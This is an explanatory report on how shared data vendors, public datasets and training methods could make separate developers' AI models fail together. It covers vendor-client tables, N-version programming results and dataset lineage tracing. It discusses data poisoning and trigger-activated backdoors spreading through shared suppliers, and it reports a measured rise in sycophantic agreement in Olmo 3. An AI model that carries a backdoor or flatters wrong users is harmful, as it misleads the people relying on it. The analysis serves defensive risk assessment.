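# Shared data vendors, datasets and training methods as a common weak point across AI developers

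## What post-training is and how separate models can fail together

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba compete with one another and train their models separately, but much of what goes into the training comes from sources they can share. Developers buy human judgements and practice tasks from outside companies, reuse public datasets and adopt each other's published methods. When two developers use the same source, one mistake or act of tampering could change both their models.

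That possibility matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. A ministry might put the same question to three developers' models and treat the answer as confirmed when all three agree. This works only if each model is right most of the time and the models' errors have separate causes, so that when one is wrong the other two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. The ministry can test the first assumption with questions it already knows the answers to. The models' answers are little help in testing the second, because three models with the same fault are just as likely to agree as three models that are right.

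### From base model to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, which a developer has trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A base model can continue a document but does not reliably answer requests. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. Suppose the ministry asks for a summary of a grant scheme in under 150 words, written for a small-business owner and including the application deadline.

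In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good answers (here, a well-written summary with the right date) and trains the model to reproduce each answer word by word. From many such pairs, the model learns to follow instructions and how replies are usually structured. The answers may be written by annotators, people paid to write, rank or grade model answers, usually through a data vendor (a company that sells developers human labels, expert-written examples or practice tasks). Answers may also come from contributors to a public dataset or from another model.

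Judging a summary is easier than writing one, so in the next stage the model produces two summaries of the grant scheme and an annotator marks the better one. A collection of these choices is called preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the developer first uses the choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. The assistant then writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In this way, a few thousand human choices can influence a very large number of answers that no person reads.

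Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the rejected one, using the model from the previous stage as the reference point. It takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

In either method, the judge can be a model instead of a person. Olmo 3 is a model family from Ai2, a US non-profit that documents its training openly. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the preferred answers for its reasoning model came from Qwen3 32B, a model made by Alibaba. Training Olmo to imitate those answers directly made it worse, while DPO on the same pairs made it better, so the useful signal was the contrast between the two answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for another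 125,000 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from a pool of 23 open models. Developers also reuse reward models. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open one, itself built on a Qwen model, and collects no new human labels for that stage.

The deadline in the ministry's summary is either right or wrong, so a program can check it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a program in place of the reward model. In our example, the program would count the words and compare the date with the correct one. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a widely used version in which the model makes a group of attempts at each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, training makes those two more likely. If none pass, training has nothing to favour, which is why *What Broke & Why* (2026)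 stresses that this stage can only reshape attempts the model already makes.

For longer work, the developer puts the model in a training environment, which is a simulated workplace or task set with an automatic grader, such as a mock inbox and a spreadsheet to fill in from it. People still write the tasks and the grader, whether they are the developer's own staff, a data vendor or the compilers of a public collection. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), for example, trains on two public sets of mathematics problems and a public set of prompts with checkable constraints. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference tuning altogether for reasoning and agent work, which shifts influence over the finished model from the people who rank answers to the people who write tasks and graders.

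Later stages of post-training do not reliably remove behavior that earlier stages introduced. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found an unintended increase in sycophantic agreement (going along with a user who is wrong) in Olmo 3's smaller model. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage, and the increase persisted through RLVR.

### Common-mode failure

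A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail. Many engineers call this a "common-cause failure", though usage varies. The problem is much older than language models, and software engineers faced it in almost exactly the same form as the ministry. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. This should be highly reliable if programs written independently also fail independently.

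Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. To be admitted to the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

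Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 handled more than 99.9% of the inputs correctly. But on 1,255 inputs two or more programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Adding up the published tables shows that roughly a fifth of all individual failures fell on an input that some other program also got wrong.

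Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher does not explain them. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several programmers remembered one of the two angles at which this happens and forgot the other. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people working alone made mistakes in the same parts. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusions because they had studied one fairly small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded that voting may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless.

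A recent repeat supports them on both points. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents running models from several developers and got 48 programs that passed the screening. They counted 429 inputs with joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common fault was a geometric shortcut that drew the wrong kind of circle around three points, and it appeared across agents and programming languages. Voting still helped, with average failures per million inputs falling from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. The worst cases show more clearly than the averages that voting removed faults specific to one program but left the shared ones. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419, which is also the number of joint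 failures within each of the three programming languages.

The pattern extends beyond one specification about radar geometry. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that, across twelve models and 224 programming problems, a vote among three programs achieved 0.43 of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given. A vote among five programs achieved only 0.44.

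### Putting a number on the shared part

Reliability engineers have a simple tool for this, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the model splits each unit's failure rate into the rate of failures that affect that unit alone and the rate of failures that affect all the units at once. Beta is the second rate divided by the total, which is also the probability that a unit's failure had a common cause.

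Applied to the ministry, let each of *n* models fail on a question with probability *p*. Then

P(all *n* fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.01 and three models fail independently, beta is zero and all three fail together on 0.01³ of questions, or one in a million. If beta is 0.1, the common part is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the independent part adds only 0.009³, which is less than one in a million. The three models then fail together on about one question in a thousand, a thousand times as often as when their failures are independent.

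| Each model fails with probability 0.01 | Independent | Beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three models fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least two of three fail | 3 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 |
| All four of four models fail | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last row matters most in practice. The common term in the formula does not contain *n*, so adding a fourth or even a tenth model does not change it. The ministry gains only by choosing models that err less often or have less in common.

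For language models, 0.1 is only a placeholder to illustrate the arithmetic. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) offers it as a presumably conservative value for a first screening of nuclear plant components, and a checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 0.01 and 0.1 for sensors. These numbers come from experience with hardware.

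The model also overstates the danger by assuming that a common cause makes every unit fail. Knight and Leveson never saw more than eight of 27 programs fail at once. If a bad dataset reaches two of the ministry's three models, the third may still give a different answer, which would alert the ministry. The ministry would also notice if all three models were wrong in different ways. But on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both err, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

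### Accidents and attacks

All of these measurements concern accidental correlation, where models or programmers share a mistake that nobody intended. Shared data can cause this, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) works out the theory for simple yes-or-no classifiers. Some errors come from chance events during training. Retraining on the same data with fresh randomness helps with these, because the new model may not repeat them. Other errors come from the data. If a shared dataset happens to contain no member of some rare group, every model trained on it may misjudge that group. Using separate datasets helps with these errors. If one model errs on a given case with probability *q*, then *t* models trained on independent data all err on it with probability *q* to the power *t*.

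Adversarial correlation arises when someone plants the mistake that models share. Poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change how a model behaves. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. If two developers train on the same poisoned data and it takes effect in both their models, the models share a fault that an outsider designed.

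The figures on accidental correlation are a poor guide to this second risk because random test inputs almost never contain a trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one ordinary prompt in ten million, a run of a million random prompts, the size of Knight and Leveson's test, has only about a one-in-ten chance of including it. Two models could therefore show unrelated everyday errors and still carry the same backdoor. Models may also, like the students, fail on the same hard questions without having a supplier in common, so similar errors don't show that an attacker could reach both models.

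In the beta-factor calculation, *p* is the frequency with which a model fails on ordinary questions, but an attacker with a working trigger can put it in a document that the ministry will paste into all three models on the day it matters. There is also no long record of past attacks from which to estimate beta, as there is of failures in pumps and valves. Even for accidental failures, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify an assumption of independence where the required reliability is very high.

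The ministry can examine how tampering would reach several developers. Engineers distinguish the root cause of a joint failure from the coupling factor, the property that exposes several units to that cause. If two developers use the same poisoned file, the file is the root cause and their shared use of it is the coupling factor. Rausand and Lundteigen list shared staff, software and procedures among the typical coupling factors in industrial plants, and all three have counterparts in post-training. The IAEA also advises care with diverse components that contain identical parts, a warning that fits language models well.

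A shared channel is a vendor, dataset, method or tool through which one change can reach several developers' models. Data vendors are a channel because the same annotators or environment builders may work for competing developers, mostly out of public view. Public datasets are easier to trace, but anyone can build on them, and a flaw can pass from one dataset into the next. A method such as DPO contains no data, so two developers don't take in the same poisoned data just by using it, although their models may become sensitive to the same kind of poisoning. The tools that come with a method, such as training libraries, ready-made reward models and graders, have particular makers, and anyone who alters one of these tools can reach every developer that installs the altered copy.

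## Which data vendors serve which AI developers

AI developers rarely publish the names of the companies that sell them training data. An outsider such as the ministry has to piece the relationships together from vendors' announcements, leaked financial documents, press reports and what annotators tell journalists. A convenient way to keep track is a table with a row for each developer and a column for each vendor, where each cell holds a grade for the evidence:

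- Confirmed: the developer or the vendor has acknowledged the relationship publicly.
- Reported: a news outlet, investor report or reference work names both sides.
- Inferred: an analyst believes the two do business, or a source links a group of vendors to a group of developers without saying who supplies whom.

An empty cell means there is no public evidence that the two companies do business, which is only a weak sign that they don't. Each entry also needs a date, because developers sometimes drop a vendor within weeks. It needs the original source too, because ten articles may all repeat one report.

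### The main vendors

Mercor, a San Francisco company that began in 2023 as a recruiting tool, is the best documented vendor because its finances have leaked. Weinberg and Hornstein described the financial documents in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The figures here come from a Chinese digest of that report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. It passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to its contractors. The digest lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clients, along with two newer developers, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

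Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). The company's announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), mentions "frontier labs" throughout but names none of them. Even the best-documented pairs of vendor and developer therefore count as reported rather than confirmed.

Surge AI grew large without outside investors, so there have been fewer investor documents to leak. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) put its 2024 revenue at over $1 billion, compared with $870 million for its rival Scale AI. An encyclopaedia entry, *Surge AI*, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic as customers, and Contrary Research's *Surge AI* reports contracts with most of the highest-valued frontier labs. But Buteau's *The Human Data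 Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* found less first-hand public evidence about Surge than about some of its peers. The evidence for Surge's entries is therefore slightly weaker than for Mercor's, although they carry the same grade.

There is less evidence about which developers Turing and AfterQuery supply. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* groups Turing with Mercor and Surge as companies whose specialised data helps labs improve their models. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, New York Post, 2026) describes Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing together as suppliers to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Pentagon. Because it lists them as a group, it doesn't establish that AfterQuery, for example, sells to Google. Handshake AI, which grew out of a job network for students and graduates, appears in both Buteau's and 茄子's surveys of the market, but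 neither names a developer that buys from it.

### How Meta's stake in Scale moved its rivals

Until mid-2025, Scale AI was the most visible vendor shared by the largest developers. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of it for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, along with several other key staff (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI then stopped using Scale, citing a conflict of interest, according to TBPN Digest. Google, Scale's largest customer, also planned to leave. Rival labs feared strategic and technical leakage, according to Reuters, as cited by Buteau. Their fear is understandable because an order for training data reveals what a developer thinks its model does badly and how it plans to fix that.

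Scale's competitors picked up the work. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million by September, and SiliconANGLE suggested that customers leaving Scale might explain part of the rise. Mercor was already growing fast, so outsiders can't tell how much. By May 2026, a jobs site for annotators was advising Scale's contractors on which vendor to move to (Pietro R., 2026, *Scale AI Slashed Contractors as Surge AI Quietly Hit $1.4B Run Rate*).

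These moves did little to separate the developers' supply chains. OpenAI and Google both left Scale but now reportedly share two other vendors, Mercor and Surge, which have also worked for Meta. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* describes a Mercor project for Meta that employed thousands of contractors. Customers left Scale because a competitor part-owned it, but they seem to have been comfortable sharing a vendor with their competitors.

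Client lists in this market go out of date quickly. In July 2026, a year after the reported departures, 茄子's survey still described Scale as a long-standing supplier to OpenAI and Google. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, a loss that *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also reported.

### Sales to Chinese developers

If American developers share vendors, the ministry might hope to get a more independent answer by adding a Chinese model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, gives this idea some support in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, written in May 2026 after visits to most of the leading labs. Lambert's group asked whether Chinese developers bought the same training environments as American ones or had a comparable industry at home, and heard that the data on offer was relatively poor and that it was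 often better to build in-house. Researchers spent a good deal of their time making environments, and bigger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba could use their own labelling teams.

Alibaba and ByteDance also recruit outside experts directly. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes their respective platforms, Siriser and Xpert, which pay teachers, engineers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan a task.

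What the visitors heard may be unreliable. Another member of the trip warned, in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, that their hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. A lab that bought from American vendors would also have had little reason to volunteer that to American visitors.

Three months later Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The figure has been widely repeated, including by King and by Dagher (2026) in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, an essay in the national-security journal Lawfare, but it has a single origin. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes, based on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* adds that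 the figure covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for training environments.

Two vendors' sales to Chinese customers offer a rough check on the $500 million estimate. Roko's Basilisk puts these sales at about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and at least $50 million in recurring revenue at AfterQuery. Mercor earned $614 million in the whole half-year, so 2% of its second-quarter revenue was less than $12.3 million, or under $50 million a year at the same pace. Together, the two vendors account for roughly a fifth of the $500 million. Surge, Turing and others would have to supply the rest, which is possible, but the estimate could also be too high. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reported that Mercor's chief confirmed in December that the company has Chinese clients and put their share at under 1% of revenue. That figure and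 the 2% may refer to different periods.

ChinaTalk's investigation, published on 11 November 2026, is the most detailed. According to EconoTimes, it linked nine vendors to work for Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The type of work and the strength of the evidence varied, and ChinaTalk did not claim that all nine had sold training environments. Its evidence is strongest for Mercor and Alibaba. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold Alibaba software engineering environments, and Forbes had earlier described messages between Mercor and an Alibaba employee that suggested a purchase.

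The evidence for other pairings is weaker. The research firm SemiAnalysis said that it believed Surge had sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. Dagher's essay omits that qualification and says that Surge sells to them, so a reader who relied on the essay would overrate the evidence. Mercor has published a guide showing how 1,928 tasks written by its specialists improved Qwen3.5, one of Alibaba's models. Mercor could have done this without selling Alibaba anything, since Alibaba lets anyone download and train the model, and the guide mentions no purchase by Alibaba.

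Lambert's account and the later reports can both be true if Chinese developers build most of their training data and buy some. $500 million a year across six labs averages about $83 million each, while Mercor received over six times that average from model developers in half a year. Whether a small purchase matters for security depends on the data it included.

硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes a boom in Chinese data vendors, with developers reportedly offering 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user working through a task. UniPat, a vendor less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million in a round led by Alibaba and joined by Tencent. If that deal goes through, two competing developers will own parts of the same vendor. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) say in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that domestic vendors supply Chinese frontier labs with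 unreliable environments, although they are also proposing to audit those environments.

Foreign vendors are also seeking the same buyers. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The Australian company Appen increasingly serves Chinese developers, The Information reported in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*.

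### The table for late 2026

| Developer | Mercor | Surge AI | Scale AI | Turing | AfterQuery | Handshake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported | Reported; ended June 2025 | Inferred | Inferred | |
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported | | Inferred | Inferred | |
| Google | Reported | Reported | Reported; planned to leave June 2025 | Inferred | Inferred | |
| Meta | Reported; suspended as of July 2026 | Reported | Confirmed as part-owner; purchases inferred | Inferred | Inferred | |
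| Microsoft | | Reported | Reported | | | |
| Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab | Reported | | | | | |
| Alibaba | Reported | | | | | |
| Moonshot, Z.ai | | Inferred | | | | |
| Chinese developers, unnamed | Confirmed | Reported | | Reported | Reported | |

Only two cells in the table contain the word "confirmed". One concerns a shareholding, and the other concerns a group of clients that Mercor has not named. The rest of the table could change if more information leaks.

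If the ministry's three models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three developers reportedly buy from both Mercor and Surge. If the ministry replaces Google's model with Alibaba's, the three developers still reportedly share Mercor, but not Surge. The table shows no vendor shared by Alibaba and Moonshot, but their rows are nearly empty, so this is weak evidence that they share none.

### Who counted the 75%?

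Dagher writes that "by one industry count" four US companies hold more than 75% of the market, but doesn't name the companies or say who did the counting. It is also unclear what "the market" covers. The sentence follows a passage about simulated workplaces, grading methods and access to human experts, so it could refer to training environments alone or to all the specialised data that developers buy. The share might be measured by revenue, contracts or environments delivered. The count presumably excludes whatever developers build for themselves.

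The 75% figure is plausible as a share of revenue. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, and Pietro R. put Surge's at $1.4 billion, while many smaller vendors rely on contracts worth a few hundred thousand dollars. The figure is harder to believe as a share of environments or contracts, because so many small companies now sell environments. It also supports Dagher's argument that the US government should restrict these companies' sales to China, since a restriction would be easier to enforce if there were only a few of them. The ministry should treat the 75% as an unsourced estimate until someone produces the original count.

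Even a sound figure wouldn't settle the ministry's question, because market share measures how much a vendor sells, not how many developers it reaches. A vendor with 30% of the market but only one customer isn't shared by any developers, while a vendor with 2% could sell the same set of coding tasks to five. The number of filled cells in a vendor's column is a better guide, and details of what the vendor supplied to each developer would be better still.

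### When a shared vendor means shared data

Much of what developers buy is made to order. According to Dagher, a developer usually runs experiments, finds what its model still can't do and goes back to the vendor with a request aimed at that gap. Some developers keep the environment in-house and, according to seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, ask vendors only for tasks, graders and worked examples that fit their specification. A vendor can also give each client a separate project with its own staff, as Mercor seems to have done for Meta. On these terms, two developers could each spend tens of millions of dollars with the same vendor without receiving any of the same files.

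Vendors also have strong reasons to sell the same product to more than one developer. Dagher, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of a high-fidelity copy of a Slack-style workplace at around $300,000, and every developer that trains office agents needs something similar. Environments sold exclusively fetch four to five times the price of those the vendor can resell. Vendors may charge this premium because they expect to find four or five buyers for an ordinary environment and want compensation for losing the others. The premium could also reflect what a buyer will pay to keep an advantage over rivals, in which case it is weaker evidence of how often vendors resell. Either way, developers who buy at the non-exclusive price accept that competitors may get the same product.

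Direct evidence of resale is patchy but consistent. Mercor's website lists "off-the-shelf data" among its products. Forbes described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk found that vendors may adapt or reuse environments. Adaptation makes exposure harder to trace, because two developers may receive environments with different names and tasks that still contain the same mock email program or grading code.

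Vendors' projects for different clients share people and methods even when they don't share files. Foody writes that Mercor's work for labs and for other businesses draws on the same experts, evaluation methods and post-training infrastructure. Contractors who lost their places when the Mercor project for Meta ended said they were then offered similar work on another project for lower pay. Annotators who have learned one client's idea of a good answer may well apply it to the next client's project. The advice to Scale's former contractors suggests that annotators also move between vendors, but it comes from a jobs site, which is weak evidence of how many do.

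Vendors can also have links that aren't obvious from their names. Before Mercor sold directly to developers, Scale asked it for a thousand programmers, according to the feature article *Feeding the machine*, so a developer that bought coding data from Scale may have been paying for Mercor's recruits. Surge owns several subsidiaries, including Data Annotation, so counting each name as a separate company overstates the number of independent suppliers. Acquisitions also link vendors. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which makes training environments (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). Deeptune had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on, and Mercor now controls that library as well as its own network of five million experts.

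Some of these kinds of overlap matter more than others. An attacker who tampers with a standard dataset once reaches every later buyer. A tampered component reaches only the customers whose adapted versions keep it. A malicious annotator would have to join each developer's project separately and get past each one's checks. The cells for Mercor and Surge in the table could stand for any of these situations, and no public source shows which applies to a given pair of developers.

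### How developers buy

How a developer buys data affects both its exposure and how much of that exposure an outsider can see. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, The Information reported that Anthropic has tried many start-ups, and that individual teams or researchers often arrange contracts themselves. At OpenAI, a central data team manages the vendor relationships. The smaller contracts range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to a few million, so a new vendor can reach $10 million in annualised revenue fairly quickly.

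When a developer buys from many small vendors, each supplies less of the training data, so a single bad delivery does less damage. But a bad delivery could come from more companies, some of them too new to have much security, and if researchers sign their own contracts, it may be hard for anyone to produce a full list of suppliers. A central team can keep that list and compare deliveries from different vendors. It may also settle on a few large vendors, which are the most likely to serve the developer's competitors as well.

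Anthropic's row in the table is therefore probably the least complete among the large developers. A start-up with one $500,000 contract seldom attracts press coverage. If it sells the same environment to a second developer, the ministry has almost no chance of finding out from public sources.

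## Tracing public datasets and model-generated data reused by several developers

When two developers buy the same private dataset, outsiders are unlikely to find out. Public datasets are easier to trace because they have names, release dates and usually a page where the makers describe their sources. Most makers start from someone else's data. They reword its questions, have a stronger model write new answers, or copy the records unchanged into a larger collection. Two developers can therefore choose datasets with different names and still train on some of the same records.

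A dataset's data lineage is the record of the datasets it was built from, the datasets those were built from, and so on back to the root datasets, which have no listed source.

### How to trace a dataset

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, automated this detective work with a group of language models. They applied it to post-training datasets on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models and data. For each dataset, their system goes through these steps:

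1. Confirm that the dataset exists and date it, using the upload date or the date of the accompanying paper, whichever is earlier.
2. Read its description page and follow the links to code, blog posts and papers.
3. List the datasets that the makers actually used, leaving out any they mention only as tests or comparisons. Note how they used each one and which passage supports the link.
4. Match informal names to exact ones, discard any "source" that is newer than the dataset it supposedly fed, and send doubtful links to a person.
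5. Repeat the process for every source until it reaches datasets that list no sources or that came out before 2020.

The documentation limits how accurate the map can be. If a dataset's maker leaves out a source, by mistake or on purpose, the map will lack that link. Some makers write only that their dataset is "based on" another, so the system can only estimate whether they copied the records or rewrote them.

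### A few old datasets feed many new ones

Li and colleagues traced 83 popular datasets covering mathematics, code, science and general conversation back to their sources, mapping 430 datasets with 971 links between them. In mathematics, 19 datasets draw directly on MATH, a collection of competition problems from 2021. Another 14 draw on GSM8K, OpenAI's set of school word problems, and 13 on NuminaMath-CoT, which was itself derived from those two. In code, the most reused datasets are TACO (reused in 11 others), APPS (10) and Google DeepMind's CodeContests (9). Reuse is less concentrated in general-purpose data, where the most reused dataset, FLAN, is reused in only seven others.

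These numbers cover only direct use, so the full reach of MATH or GSM8K is wider. But a newer dataset partway down the tree may be a better target for an attacker. Thousands of people already have clean copies of MATH and GSM8K, and anyone could expose a change by comparing files. A newer dataset has fewer old copies to compare it with and may still gain many descendants.

The map contains 41 general-purpose roots from 2024 but only five from 2025. Over the same period, the number of new mathematics datasets derived from earlier ones rose from 18 to 33. Li and colleagues conclude that the community has largely stopped gathering broad new material and now refines what it has. Their method may account for part of the drop, because it includes a root only if the root is popular or a popular dataset draws on it, and roots from 2025 have had less time to meet either condition. But the rise in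 mathematics datasets shows that the map does include recent data, so timing probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

*OpenDataArena* (2025), an earlier project from the same Shanghai laboratory, gives a similar map with longer chains. Its team traced 70 datasets back to a total of 411, with 941 links, and the reuse counts are close (16 for MATH, 13 each for GSM8K and NuminaMath-CoT). But the average mathematics dataset is 5.18 steps from its earliest ancestor, compared with 2.92 in *Tracing the Roots*, and the gap is wider for general data, at 4.83 against 1.05. Li and colleagues picked their starting datasets mainly by popularity, while the OpenDataArena team picked those that produced the best models. The low general-purpose average in *Tracing the Roots* probably also reflects the 68% of its general datasets that are roots.

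The longer chains are more relevant to the ministry because they tend to lie behind the datasets that work best, which developers have most reason to use. One of these, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, ranked first in mathematics on two base models. It lists 19 sources, and the OpenDataArena team counted 435 ancestors behind them. That total must include some datasets more than once, since the team's map has only 411, but a developer that adopts this dataset still relies on data from many people it does not know.

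### Following test questions downstream

A link between two datasets doesn't prove that any particular record passed from one to the other. One way to check is to search the later dataset for questions from benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that researchers use to test models. Anyone can do this because the questions are public and distinctive. Developers are supposed to keep them out of training data, because a model that has seen them will score too well.

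Take OmniThought-0528, a set of reasoning examples that Alibaba published in 2025. Tracing it backwards leads by two routes to TheoremQA, a benchmark about applying theorems. Li and colleagues searched several datasets along the way for exact copies of its 799 questions:

| Steps from TheoremQA | One route | Another route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MathInstruct: 535 questions | Open-Platypus: 564 questions |
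| 2 | OpenThoughts2-1M: 71 | OpenHermes-2.5: 498 |
| 3 | OmniThought: no count | WebInstructSub: no count |
| 4 | OmniThought-0528: 35 | DeepMath-103K: no count |
| 5 | | OmniThought: no count |
| 6 | | OmniThought-0528: 35 |

Thirty-five questions, about 4% of the benchmark, came through at least four rounds of selection by different makers. Some makers may have filtered out the other questions or taken only a sample, and others may have reworded them. An exact search would miss reworded questions, so the true number could be higher than 35.

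Larger shares of a benchmark carry over when fewer datasets lie in between. Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset, contains 1,672 of the 4,406 questions (38%) in the olympiad benchmark Omni-MATH. Its developers did not use Omni-MATH itself, but they used two datasets that contained 79% and 58% of its questions. In all, Li and colleagues found questions from five benchmarks in 19 datasets.

UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its creators took the questions directly from the benchmark and presumably documented this, since the tracing method relies on documentation. A developer who doesn't know about the overlap may later train on UltraFeedback and report a TruthfulQA score, accidentally testing the model on questions it was trained on.

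An altered record could spread by the same routes, but it would face more obstacles than a benchmark question. A quality filter should not remove a good benchmark question, but it might catch a wrong answer or odd phrase in a tampered record. The counts above also cover only questions. Makers of reasoning datasets often keep a question but have a stronger model write a new answer, which would remove a tampered answer even if a trigger in the question survived.

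Some datasets do copy complete records, however. Li and colleagues found that 46% of the records in open-instruct-v1 were exact duplicates, in both question and answer. Its makers copied both Self-Instruct and Alpaca, and Alpaca already drew on Self-Instruct, so a tampered record in Self-Instruct could have entered twice. The risk is therefore greater in large collections that copy whole records than in those that regenerate every answer.

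The effect of a record in the training data can be hard to see until post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of two benchmarks' test questions near the start of a long training run. By the end of the run, the model had lost almost all of its advantage over an otherwise identical model trained without the questions. After further post-training on clean data, the advantage returned and exceeded two percentage points in nearly every comparison. The models were small, with at most four billion parameters, and the leaked material was harmless, but the result is still a reason to test models after post-training as well as before it.

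### The best-known collections and who has used them

The lineage maps link datasets to other datasets, not to finished models. To find out which developer trained on what, one has to read what the developers themselves have published. Five well-known collections show the range:

| Collection | Published by | Where the answers or judgements came from | Documented user |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Anthropic | Annotators compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness | Meta, for Llama 2's reward models |
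| UltraFeedback (2023) | OpenBMB, a Chinese research group | GPT-4 scored answers from a range of models | Hugging Face, for Zephyr |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Nvidia | Annotators hired through Scale AI rated answers | Skywork, a Chinese developer, for its reward models |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Ai2 | 18 earlier datasets feed the main instruction mixture directly | Ai2, for OLMo 2 |
| Llama-Nemotron (2025) | Nvidia | Other developers' models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote many of the answers | Nvidia, for its Llama-Nemotron models |

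These uses date from 2023 to 2025, and the developers may have changed their training methods since. They still show that data passes between companies and across national borders. Meta trained on judgements that Anthropic had collected, and Skywork trained on ratings that Nvidia had bought through Scale. In Skywork's case, a careless or malicious annotator at an American data vendor could have influenced a Chinese developer that had no contract with the vendor.

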